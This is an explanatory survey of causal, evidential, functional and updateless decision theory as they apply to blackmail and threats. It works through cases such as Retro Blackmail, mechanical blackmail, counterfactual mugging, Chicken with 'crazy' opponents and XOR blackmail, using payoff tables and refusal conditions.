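Gauthier could retreat again and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. Parfit thinks Gauthier would then have to give up his account of promises, since a trustworthy person would often do better to lose that disposition once payment was due. On the standard view, a rational act is the one that can be expected to be best for the agent. People already have reason on this view to acquire useful dispositions when they can, but acting on those dispositions need not be rational. The same is true of threats under CDT.

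### Rewriting the decision procedure

A software agent might avoid the difficulty of sticking to a resolution by editing the program that makes its choices. Soares and Fallenstein examine when CDT would recommend this. Their first example is an agent that is about to be copied exactly and then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent change itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. After the copying, CDT recommends against the change, because it would affect only one of the players.

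Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that, at any time t, CDT tells an agent to replace its decision procedure with one that will always choose what would have been best given the causal relations at t. The new procedure resists a blackmailer who will base a forecast on the rewritten agent, because the rewriting affects that forecast, but not one who bases it on the agent as it was before.

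The resulting case, Retro Blackmail, keeps the sums from the earlier case of the stock-trading AI system and the virus. The researcher demands $100 million, the virus would cost each side $150 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of payment. This time he already has a copy of the system's original source code, and the system has a chance to modify itself to refuse payment before he decides. He knows about this chance and allows for it when he uses the original code to predict what the system will do.

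The system would plainly do best to be one that takes the opportunity to commit itself to refusing. The researcher would see from the code that it was going to do so, and would not release the virus. A CDT system reasons from the following losses.

| | Researcher forecasts payment and releases the virus | Researcher forecasts refusal and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| System leaves itself unchanged | −$100 million | $0 |
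| System commits itself to refuse | −$150 million | $0 |

The system cannot now alter the old code or what the researcher infers from it, so CDT holds the column fixed, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Leaving itself unchanged is $50 million better in the left-hand column and no worse in the right-hand one, so the system stays as it is. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

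A system that follows CDT can even pay to avoid the modification that would have protected it. Let p be the probability the system assigns to the researcher having predicted payment. The system then treats the modification as an expected loss of $50 million × p. Soares and Fallenstein note that p could consistently be 1, in which case the system would give up $49 million to prevent the change.

Even if the system could modify itself before the researcher obtained the code, this would not help, because he would still be reading the original version, which later edits cannot change. Other precommitments have the same limit, since lawyers, reputations and drugs all protect a target by changing what the threatener later learns. Someone who knew the restaurant owner well might have predicted last year whether the owner would hire a lawyer to refuse demands, and might act on that prediction without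 checking again. If the owner follows CDT, he will see no point in hiring the lawyer to deter that person.

Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with an argument that would lead the system to accept the modification. The researcher is studying an instance of the system's own reasoning, which will consider the same modification and reach the same conclusion. So if the system accepts the modification, the researcher will have predicted that it would refuse to pay, and won't use the virus. This argument assumes that a forecast based on the old code depends on a decision the system has yet to make, and CDT rejects that assumption.

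## How functional decision theory responds to a threat

Functional decision theory keeps most of CDT's method. The agent still compares acts by expected utility, and she still evaluates an act by setting a variable in a graph and recalculating whatever depends on it. The variable she sets is a different one, however. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

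E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is again the utility of the outcome, and x is what she has observed. P stands for her probabilities and G for her graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure when it starts from those beliefs and that observation. The corresponding formula for CDT is E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). The two formulas differ in two ways:

- **What the agent sets.** Under CDT, she sets her physical act and recalculates its effects. Under FDT, she sets the output of her decision procedure and recalculates everything that depends on that output. This includes her act, but it can also include someone else's prediction of the act.
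- **What she does with an observation.** Under CDT, she updates her beliefs on what she has seen and then holds the past fixed. Under FDT, she uses the observation to select which output to set. Her procedure's answer to "a letter has come" is one variable, and its answer to "no letter has come" is another. If she sees a letter, she sets her answer to the letter, but she does not assume that the letter would have come whatever that answer was.

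*Cheating Death in Damascus* sums up the change of variable in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

An FDT agent's graph therefore needs variables for the results of computations as well as for physical events. One of these variables stands for the result of the computation she is carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless. She can have a variable for the result before she knows its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. In their examples they take the graph as given, since nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a computation's output. They prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but they don't use it because it gives the same answers in the cases they discuss.

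### What a prediction depends on

A prediction belongs in the graph for the same reason that we can infer from one calculator's display what another will show for the same sum. The inference would hold even if humans and aliens had built the calculators to different designs on opposite sides of the universe. The possibility of a fault, such as a cosmic ray striking one circuit and changing a digit, makes the inference less certain but does not invalidate it.

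Yudkowsky and Soares think a choice and a prediction of it are related in the same way. The predictor works from a representation of the agent's reasoning, such as a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation. The better the representation, the more closely the prediction follows the agent's conclusion. The predictor does not have to reason as the agent does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the agent's decision function as an input to the predictor's decision function, which is enough to connect the prediction with the choice.

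Logical dependence also includes ordinary cause and effect, but not coincidence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the sum, because she would have written something else if the sum had been different. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

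Functional decision theory (FDT) does not require the future to affect the past. An FDT agent who understands physics will agree that no signal travels from her choice back to the prediction.

The order of events matters little to either theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay by a defender of FDT, describes a case in which the predictor makes the forecast after the agent has committed to her choice, but without seeing it. A CDT agent still treats the forecast as independent of her choice, since her choice does not cause it. An FDT agent treats it as dependent on her reasoning, as she would if the predictor had made it the day before.

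A critic could still object that FDT agents are deluded, because they act as though they controlled mathematical facts and past events. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents are no better off in a deterministic world. A CDT agent in that world can perform only one act, yet she decides by imagining herself performing several. An FDT agent similarly imagines several outputs of a procedure that can give only one.

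### Mechanical blackmail under FDT

In mechanical blackmail, the target holds a letter from a perfect predictor who demands $1,000. If he follows FDT, he considers the answer that his procedure gives to the letter, and works out what would follow from each possibility:

1. **Suppose the answer is "pay".** The blackmailer's prediction depends on this answer, so she predicts payment and runs the program. The letter arrives, he pays, and he loses $1,000.
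2. **Suppose the answer is "refuse".** She predicts refusal and leaves the program alone. No letter arrives, nobody publishes the secret, and he loses nothing.

The functional decision theorist refuses because, when he supposes that his procedure's answer is "refuse", the chance that a letter comes falls to zero. He therefore expects to lose nothing, which is better than losing $1,000 by paying. He accepts that he would lose $1,000,000 if a letter came and he refused, but that loss doesn't affect his calculation because its probability is zero.

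An EDT target pays, as a CDT target does. Once he knows the letter has come, learning that he was going to refuse would be terrible news.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the FDT target ignores the letter in his hand, because without it he would have been choosing his answer to a different situation. They think he should allow that if his action were different, he might have observed something different. So he judges refusal by imagining a world in which he never received the letter.

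Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this cannot be what "if I were to refuse" means in English, since it is trivially true that if he were to refuse, he would refuse. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop such wording and say instead that the agent supposes that FDT outputs "refuse" in this problem and asks what else would then be true. This suggestion makes the theory clearer but no less strange, and it does not change the calculation above.

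If the blackmailer never errs, an FDT target never receives the letter, so it is unclear what it means to say that he refuses with the letter in his hand. Soares discusses a similar letter with an anonymous correspondent in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor has to imagine the target receiving it and work out what he would do. His disposition to refuse therefore affects her decision, even though the scene she imagines never takes place.

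Under both theories, then, the target has to imagine something impossible. The CDT target imagines that a perfect predictor has made a mistake, and the FDT target imagines that the letter he is reading never came. Soares argues that this is unavoidable, since any agent who will perform only one act has to consider others in order to choose. Soares takes the dispute to be about which impossibilities to imagine.

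The same procedure sometimes leads an FDT agent to pay when a CDT agent would not. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. The driver foresees this and leaves him to die, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. An FDT agent pays, because if his decision procedure had the output "keep the money", the driver would probably have left him in the desert.

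*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* works through this case with a driver who makes mistakes. An agent whose decision procedure is to keep the money still has a 30% chance of a lift, so his expected loss is 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000. An agent who would pay does better if his own chance of a lift is even slightly above 30%. An FDT agent therefore gives whichever answer leads to the best result through other people's expectations of it, with no bias towards defiance.

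### The condition for refusing

Real threateners also make mistakes, and then an FDT target can find himself holding the letter. Whether he should refuse depends on how often this would happen. Suppose that payment would certainly prevent the harm and refusal would certainly bring it. If his procedure's answer is "pay", he receives the threat with probability s and loses the demand, c, so his expected loss is s × c. If the answer is "refuse", he receives the threat with probability q and suffers the harm, D, so his expected loss is q × D. Under FDT he refuses when

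q × D < s × c

The target uses the values of s and q he would have assigned before the threat arrived, because he does not update on receiving it. The difference between s and q must also come from the threatener's forecast depending on the target's reasoning, not from mere correlation.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay and threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. With s = 1, paying costs $1,000, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. The FDT target refuses, even though he knows when he reads the letter that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that he is about to lose a million dollars. The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that rate he pays.

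Yudkowsky and Soares write that he pays if the error rate is "0.011%". This must be a slip, presumably for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 and he would refuse. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100 and he would pay.

The table applies the condition to the blackmailer and to the restaurant customer, who demands $100 and threatens a loss of $2,000.

| Threatener | s | q | Expected cost of paying (s × c) | Expected cost of refusing (q × D) | Reply under FDT |
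|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer who never errs | 1 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| Blackmailer who threatens 0.09% of refusers | 1 | 0.0009 | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| Blackmailer who threatens 0.1% of refusers | 1 | 0.001 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| Blackmailer who threatens 0.11% of refusers | 1 | 0.0011 | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| Customer who threatens 2% of refusers | 0.6 | 0.02 | $60 | $40 | Refuse |
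| Customer who threatens 5% of refusers | 0.6 | 0.05 | $60 | $100 | Pay |
| Customer who threatens everyone | 1 | 1 | $100 | $2,000 | Pay |

In the original restaurant example, the customer threatens 5% of the owners who would refuse. If he is certain to post his story after a refusal, the owner should pay under FDT as well as under CDT. The customer predicts refusals well, but not well enough to make refusing worthwhile when the harm is twenty times the demand. The owner would do better by refusing only if the customer threatened fewer than 3% of refusers.

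If a threatener does not try to predict his targets, s equals q and the condition becomes D < c. An FDT target then pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm, as a CDT target would, because his reasoning cannot deter a threatener who ignores it.

A threatener might even prefer targets who will refuse, perhaps because he enjoys punishing defiance. Suppose he threatens 60% of refusers but only 20% of payers, and the harm is $2,000. A policy of refusing costs $1,200 on average, and an FDT target will pay any demand up to $6,000 because being known to pay prevents most of these threats. A CDT target would refuse a demand for $2,500 and lose $2,000 instead.

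An FDT agent, then, does not refuse all threats.

### How accurate the threatener must be

Dividing both sides of the condition by s × D shows that refusal is better when q/s is smaller than c/D. That is, the probability of threatening a refuser, divided by the probability of threatening a payer, must be smaller than the demand divided by the harm. When the demand is small compared with the harm, refusal is better only if the threatener can distinguish refusers from payers very accurately. When the demand is half the harm and a customer threatens 60% of payers, the owner should refuse if the customer threatens fewer than 30% of refusers.

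Schwarz gives the example of a blackmailer who asks for $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you, and says that FDT would have you refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, refusing is better only if he threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz calls him "extremely reliable", which may or may not mean that reliable. If he is any less accurate, you should pay under FDT too.

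Defenders of refusal often assume a predictor at least that accurate. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The extortionist would also lose something if the company refused, so it attacks only companies that it predicts will pay, and it is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. With such a predictor, refusal is better unless the data is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. The essay accepts the loss in the rare bad case because the same policy succeeds in all the others. That reasoning fits the example, but a company facing human criminals would need to estimate how many firms the criminals attack without a good idea of whether those firms will pay.

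Even a small doubt about whether the threatener is predicting can change the answer. Suppose that before any letter arrived, the target of mechanical blackmail thought there was a 99% chance that the blackmailer was a perfect predictor and a 1% chance that she would run the program on anyone. Then q is at least 0.01, refusing costs at least $10,000, and he should pay. In the same essay's "pragmatic" version of FDT, the agent weighs each supposed link between her reasoning and the world by the probability that it is real. She follows CDT where she can find no link she could use to her advantage.

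The condition also limits how much a threatener can extract. A CDT target of mechanical blackmail would pay any sum below $1,000,000. If the blackmailer had an error rate of 0.09%, and that rate stayed the same whatever she demanded, an FDT target would pay only up to $900.

So far the threatener has been certain to carry out the threat. More generally, with h₁ and h₀ again the probabilities of the harm after refusal and after payment, an FDT target refuses when

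q × h₁ × D < s × (c + h₀ × D)

When s equals q, they cancel and leave CDT's rule for refusing. FDT therefore gives a different answer from CDT only if the target's disposition affects his chance of receiving the threat.

For the restaurant owner facing his original customer, with h₀ = 0, this gives the same 60% threshold that a CDT owner would use to decide beforehand whether to bind himself. A CDT owner abandons that threshold once the threat has arrived, but an FDT owner keeps to it without needing a lawyer or locked account. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as one of the theory's main advantages, because its followers act as they would have committed to act, without having to foresee the problem or pay for a commitment.

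### Claims of stability and success

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent who has received the letter by mistake would not want to follow CDT just this once, pay the $1,000, and go back to FDT afterwards, despite the obvious temptation. If her procedure switched to CDT on receiving a threat, a blackmailer could predict the switch and would threaten her more often. By her own calculation, planning to make an exception is equivalent to answering "pay". They conclude that FDT is, so far as they know, reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning that an agent who follows it will not want to replace it.

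CDT lacks this stability because it can recommend that an agent adopt a different procedure for future problems. Yudkowsky and Soares count this heavily against CDT, because they think a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, regard this inconsistency over time as rational.

A CDT agent could compromise by following FDT in problems that begin after today and CDT in those that have already begun. In the MIRI exchange, Soares argues against this with the Retro Blackmail case, in which a CDT system pays $100 million because the researcher's forecast is based on the system's old source code. An FDT system refuses because it treats that forecast as depending on its own answer, and it doesn't need to modify itself first.

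Soares admits that this would not persuade a true CDT agent. CDT is internally consistent, and such an agent would treat a forecast based on old code as settled. He offers the case to people who have not yet chosen a theory and who find it hard to believe that a rational system would let itself be exploited this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more broadly that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A blackmail problem is fair in this sense if the blackmailer threatens people because she predicts that they will pay, but not if she publishes the secrets of everyone who follows FDT, whatever they would reply. No theory can do best in every unfair problem, because someone could always decide to punish its followers.

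Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence that FDT wins in all fair problems is that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. They offer no proof. Schwarz disputes that FDT agents do better even in blackmail cases, and whether doing better would show that they were rational is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares also lack an exact definition of fairness. They describe a game in which a copy of an FDT agent makes a choice, and anyone who then makes the same choice is penalised. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. The penalty depends only on what each player does, yet Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who had to act differently from a copy of himself. They do not know how to find the right comparison in general, so their claim about fair problems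 is not yet precise enough to prove.

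## Choosing a policy in advance: updateless decision theory

An FDT target refuses because he judges his answer to a threat by the probabilities he held before the threat arrived. Updateless decision theory (UDT) does the same with everything an agent learns. The agent follows the policy that looks best by its starting beliefs, even when an observation shows that another act would now serve it better. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls these starting beliefs the agent's prior.

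### Dai's first version

*Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent as a program, S, that receives its memories and observations as an input, X, and returns an output, Y. S chooses an output by working out what would follow if it returned Y on input X. These consequences include effects on programs that use S, or something logically equivalent to S, as a subroutine. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program that contains S.

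The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it starts with a list of possible ones and a utility for each way they could run. It estimates how likely each course of events would be under each output, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It keeps a universe on the list even when an observation has ruled it out. It can ignore a universe only if S never receives X there and nothing there depends on what S would do with X.

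In mechanical blackmail, X is the letter. Whether the blackmailer sends it depends on how S would respond, so even after the letter arrives, the calculation still includes the universe in which the blackmailer foresees a refusal and sends nothing. The target therefore refuses, as he does under FDT.

UDT agents still respond to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent states the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Bayesian updating gives the same figures, but the UDT agent reaches them by comparing ways of responding to draws, without revising its beliefs.

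### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's first version picks an output only for the input it has received. This fails when copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 only if their choices differ.

Copy 1 has to decide what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it supposes that copy 2 will choose the same letter, both options are worth nothing. If it supposes that copy 2 will choose the opposite letter, both options are worth $10, and it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

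Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies before considering its input. Of the four policies here, the two that assign different letters to the two numbers tie for best. Both copies break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy. Each then outputs the letter that policy assigns to its number and collects $10.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. The expected utility of a policy *f* is

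EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over every possible course of events, E. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E, supposing that it implements *f*. The agent finds the best policy, *f*\*, before it looks at any input. When it receives X, it returns *f*\*(X).

The correction works because the copies share their code and preferences. It is not a general method for agents that differ in either, such as a threatener and its target.

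The FDT formula in the previous section sets the answer to one observation at a time, so it resembles Dai's first version of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which resembles UDT 1.1. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai calls FDT MIRI's "variant of UDT". FDT and UDT differ mainly in how they represent dependence. FDT uses a graph with a variable for the output of the decision procedure, while UDT relies on the agent's estimates of how whole programs would run. When a single target answers a single threat, both theories lead to the same choice.

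### Counterfactual mugging

A perfect blackmailer never threatens a target who would refuse, so the target loses nothing by having that policy. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a case in which following the best policy can mean losing money. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had no warning of the game, and you will never meet Omega again.

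Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. So UDT agents pay. CDT and EDT agents keep their money, although according to LessWrong both would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked before the toss.

An agent that ignores the update loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads. Omega doesn't need to be very accurate for paying to be the better policy. With these sums, it only needs to be more than one percentage point likelier to reward a payer than a refuser when the coin lands heads.

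Nesov concedes that handing over the money seems absurd once the coin has landed. A commenter on the post defends paying on the grounds that you should want to be someone who pays, and that you can't be such a person unless you pay when asked. Lewis's reply to Gauthier, that approving of a disposition does not commit anyone to approving of the act, applies here too. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* avoids this dispute by treating payment as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory that leads to the same recommendations.

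A symmetrical version makes the case for paying look stronger. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. People who would pay gain $9,900 every time, and people who would refuse gain nothing. In Nesov's version, someone who pays on tails ends up poorer than someone who refuses, and only a person who still gives weight to heads will count that as a success.

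Another comment introduces No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet one or the other. With Nesov's sums, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. When you meet Omega, you know you haven't met No-mega, but a UDT agent still counts the money No-mega might have paid. Updateless reasoning can therefore favour either paying or refusing Omega, depending on the prior.

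### Two kinds of threatener

A target's prior about threateners matters in the same way. Suppose a share r of threateners are perfect predictors, who threaten only people who would pay, and the remaining 1 − r threaten everyone. Both kinds carry out the threat if the target refuses and leave him alone if he pays, and he cannot tell them apart.

Both kinds threaten a target who would pay (s = 1), and only the second kind threatens one who would refuse (q = 1 − r). A UDT target refuses on the same condition as an FDT target, which here becomes

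1 − r < c/D

In mechanical blackmail, c/D is 0.001, so the target should refuse only if fewer than one in a thousand threateners threaten everyone. If the restaurant owner faces a demand for $800 and a threatened harm of $2,000, c/D is 0.4, and he should refuse if fewer than 40% of threateners threaten everyone.

| Demand | Harm | Share who threaten everyone | Cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | Better policy |
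|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.05% | $1,000 | $500 | Refuse |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Pay |
| $800 | $2,000 | 30% | $800 | $600 | Refuse |
| $800 | $2,000 | 50% | $800 | $1,000 | Pay |

In the third row, an owner whose policy is to refuse but who is threatened anyway can infer that the threatener threatens everyone. He will lose $2,000 when he could have lost $800. He is in the same position as the person who pays Omega on tails, because his policy benefits him only in the 70% of cases in which nobody threatens him.

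If the target can tell the two kinds apart, he can refuse predictors and pay the others, which costs him (1 − r) × c. With the figures in the third row, that is $240, compared with $600 for refusing everyone and $800 for paying everyone. This policy is at least as good as either of the others for any r, provided the demand is smaller than the harm.

Predictors earn nothing from such a target, so they gain by passing as people who threaten everyone. If 30% of threateners really do threaten everyone and every predictor can imitate them, the owner can't usefully tell the two apart and should go back to refusing everyone. If only some predictors can imitate them, he has to compare the savings with the extra payments. With these sums, paying anyone who appears to threaten indiscriminately is the better policy as long as fewer than about 64% of predictors can do so.

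Imitation is harder to resist when the demand is tiny compared with the harm. In the second row of the table, the target does better by paying even if every predictor is an impostor, because the genuine 1% would cost him $10,000 on average if he refused. The predictors then profit from the presence of a few people who don't predict.

### Mistaken priors

All these calculations use the target's prior, which may be wrong. Suppose the owner in the $800 case believes that 10% of threateners threaten everyone, when the true figure is 60%. He refuses, expecting to lose $200 on average, but his average loss is actually $1,200. Paying would have cost him $800.

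If he faces many threateners, continuing threats are evidence of his mistake, but whether he can act on that evidence depends on his prior. If he gave reasonable weight to higher figures from the start, his best policy might have been to refuse at first and begin paying after a certain number of threats. By following that policy he would learn, as Dai's agent does with the urn. If he was certain of the 10%, no number of threats will change his response, because he judges every possible response by that mistaken belief.

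In a variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, each time citing the same coin toss. The agent still evaluates each request using its prior, which gave heads and tails equal probability, so each payment looks as good as the first. It pays $5,200 in a year and has no reason to stop.

UDT agents don't need to avoid information, since their policy settles in advance what to do with it. But they must decide which information to act on. An agent that lets its behaviour depend on what it learns can adapt to its circumstances, but it also gives other people a way to steer it. For example, an owner who will start paying after the fifth threat he receives is safe from predictors until then, and a target for them afterwards. Resolving this conflict requires some beliefs about who the other people are, so agents with different priors will resolve it differently.

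### Revising the prior

A prior can also be defective because the agent never thought of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first and she sees the move. She loses 1 if she swerves when the opponent keeps going, and 10 if they crash. A normal opponent predicts her policy perfectly and keeps going only if she will swerve. A "crazy" one keeps going whatever her policy is.

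Let p be the prior probability that the opponent is crazy. If Alice always keeps going, her expected loss is 10p, because normal opponents give way. If she swerves whenever the opponent keeps going, she loses 1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10. This is the same condition as for the two kinds of threatener, with a demand of 1 and a harm of 10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents and plans to keep going. Then her opponent keeps going too, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this idea and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she would have given to crazy opponents at the outset, had she thought of them, and adopts the policy that is best under that revised prior. If her answer is 1/2, she swerves. Her opponent's move only draws her attention to a possibility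 she had left out. Unlike in ordinary updating, she doesn't count it as evidence about which kind of opponent she is facing.

Normal opponents can exploit this. If they foresee that Alice will swerve once the idea occurs to her, they keep going to make it occur to her. Macé and colleagues also define a version in which she refuses to change her policy if the change would make her exploitable, but she then sometimes crashes into opponents she considers quite likely to be crazy. No version can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer optimality because they think an agent who endorses the revised prior should accept what follows from it.

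Open-mindedness does not obviously help the restaurant owner, who had considered indiscriminate threateners but misjudged how many there were. In a comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one of the three adds that an agent may also revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors. Such reflection might correct the owner's mistake. However, the more readily an agent reconsiders its prior after a bad result, the closer it comes to ordinary updating, and the more a threatener gains by causing bad results. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its priors.

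### Uncertainty about logic

Dai's agent also needs beliefs about mathematics, because it must estimate how programs will run before running them. In his 2009 post, Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies these beliefs, but he leaves open how to build one.

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit gives odd and even equal chances, so a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. If the agent then calculates that the digit is odd, should it still pay? To do so, it must act as though the digit could be even, though it has proved otherwise. It must also choose which earlier state of ignorance to use as its prior, and a faster calculator might never have been ignorant of the digit.

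The same question arises with threats because a forecast is the result of a calculation. A target who studies a blackmailer's program and works out that it threatens everyone has learned a logical fact. He pays if he acts on that fact, but if he treats it as he treats the letter, he keeps refusing for the sake of cases he has proved impossible. One compromise is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent keeps its $100 once it knows the digit, and gives up the chance at $10,000 that a more thoroughly updateless agent would have had. FDT does not settle the question, because its formula takes the agent's beliefs about what depends on a computation as given.

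By 2023, Dai was unsure whether UDT was "even on the right track". He argued that work on it had mainly uncovered new problems. One is how human beings should reason about correlations between their own decisions and other people's, since they cannot treat these as well-defined mathematical questions. Another is how to determine what would follow if a computation gave a different output, a gap that Levinstein and Soares had conceded in FDT. Dai wrote that he knew of no definitive solution to any of the problems on his list, and that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory. Others have continued, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents using several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time.

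### Infra-Bayesian agents

Another response to unreliable priors is to do without a prior where there is no good basis for one. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent averages over the uncertainty it can express as probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working version for simple repeated choices.

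Their agent considers a set of policies, including random mixtures of acts. It calculates each policy's expected reward under every hypothesis it allows, then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent keeps the value of those events as a constant, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would discard it. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. UDT agents likewise continue to count cases that their observations have excluded.

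Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the policy's probability of one-boxing, and its accuracy varies from 50% (chance) to 100%. One-boxing has the higher expected reward when the accuracy is above 55%. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy both above and below that threshold.

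The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, and assuming the worst made no difference. It took one box because it compared policies in a problem where the reward depends on the policy. A UDT agent with the same information would have done the same.

A second experiment measures how a wrong prior affects performance. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which yields 1 unit of reward 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the option with the more frequent reward occasionally causes a loss of 1,000 units. When 99% of worlds were risky but a standard Bayesian agent initially believed that 1% were, its catastrophe rate was 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, had a rate of 4%, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When most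 worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median shortfall from the best policy of 39.6 units, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

None of the experiments involves a threat. Threats are difficult because the agent sees something that depends on the prediction before it chooses, and in the Newcomb test it does not. The test therefore does not show whether the agent would keep to a policy of refusal after receiving a demand.

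Suppose that a target follows the worst-case rule, cannot put any probability on r, and thinks that every threatener might be indiscriminate. At worst, he loses c by paying and D by refusing, so he pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm. Perfect predictors can then collect from him without disguising themselves.

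## Telling logical dependence from mere correlation

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but only FDT ignores correlations that have nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. The XOR blackmail puzzle shows why this difference matters when someone demands money. "XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

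In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
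- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

She has just received the letter, which explains this rule. The sender has no power over the termites, so the letter isn't a threat in the usual sense, but the sender still profits by predicting who will pay.

### The cost of paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein give an earlier version with larger sums. An AI system that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the system's source code and predicts it perfectly, learns whether the scandal is real and asks for $100 million under the same rule.

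| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that would pay | Message arrives; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| System that would refuse | No message; loses nothing | Message arrives; loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The payer loses an average of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. The scandal costs each system $0.6 million on average, and the payer's other $99.6 million goes to the researcher.

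An EDT system pays. Given that the message has come, a system that pays has no scandal and loses $100 million, while one that refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million. Paying is therefore better news by $50 million, although it does nothing to prevent a scandal. David Lewis called this sort of choice "an irrational policy of managing the news".

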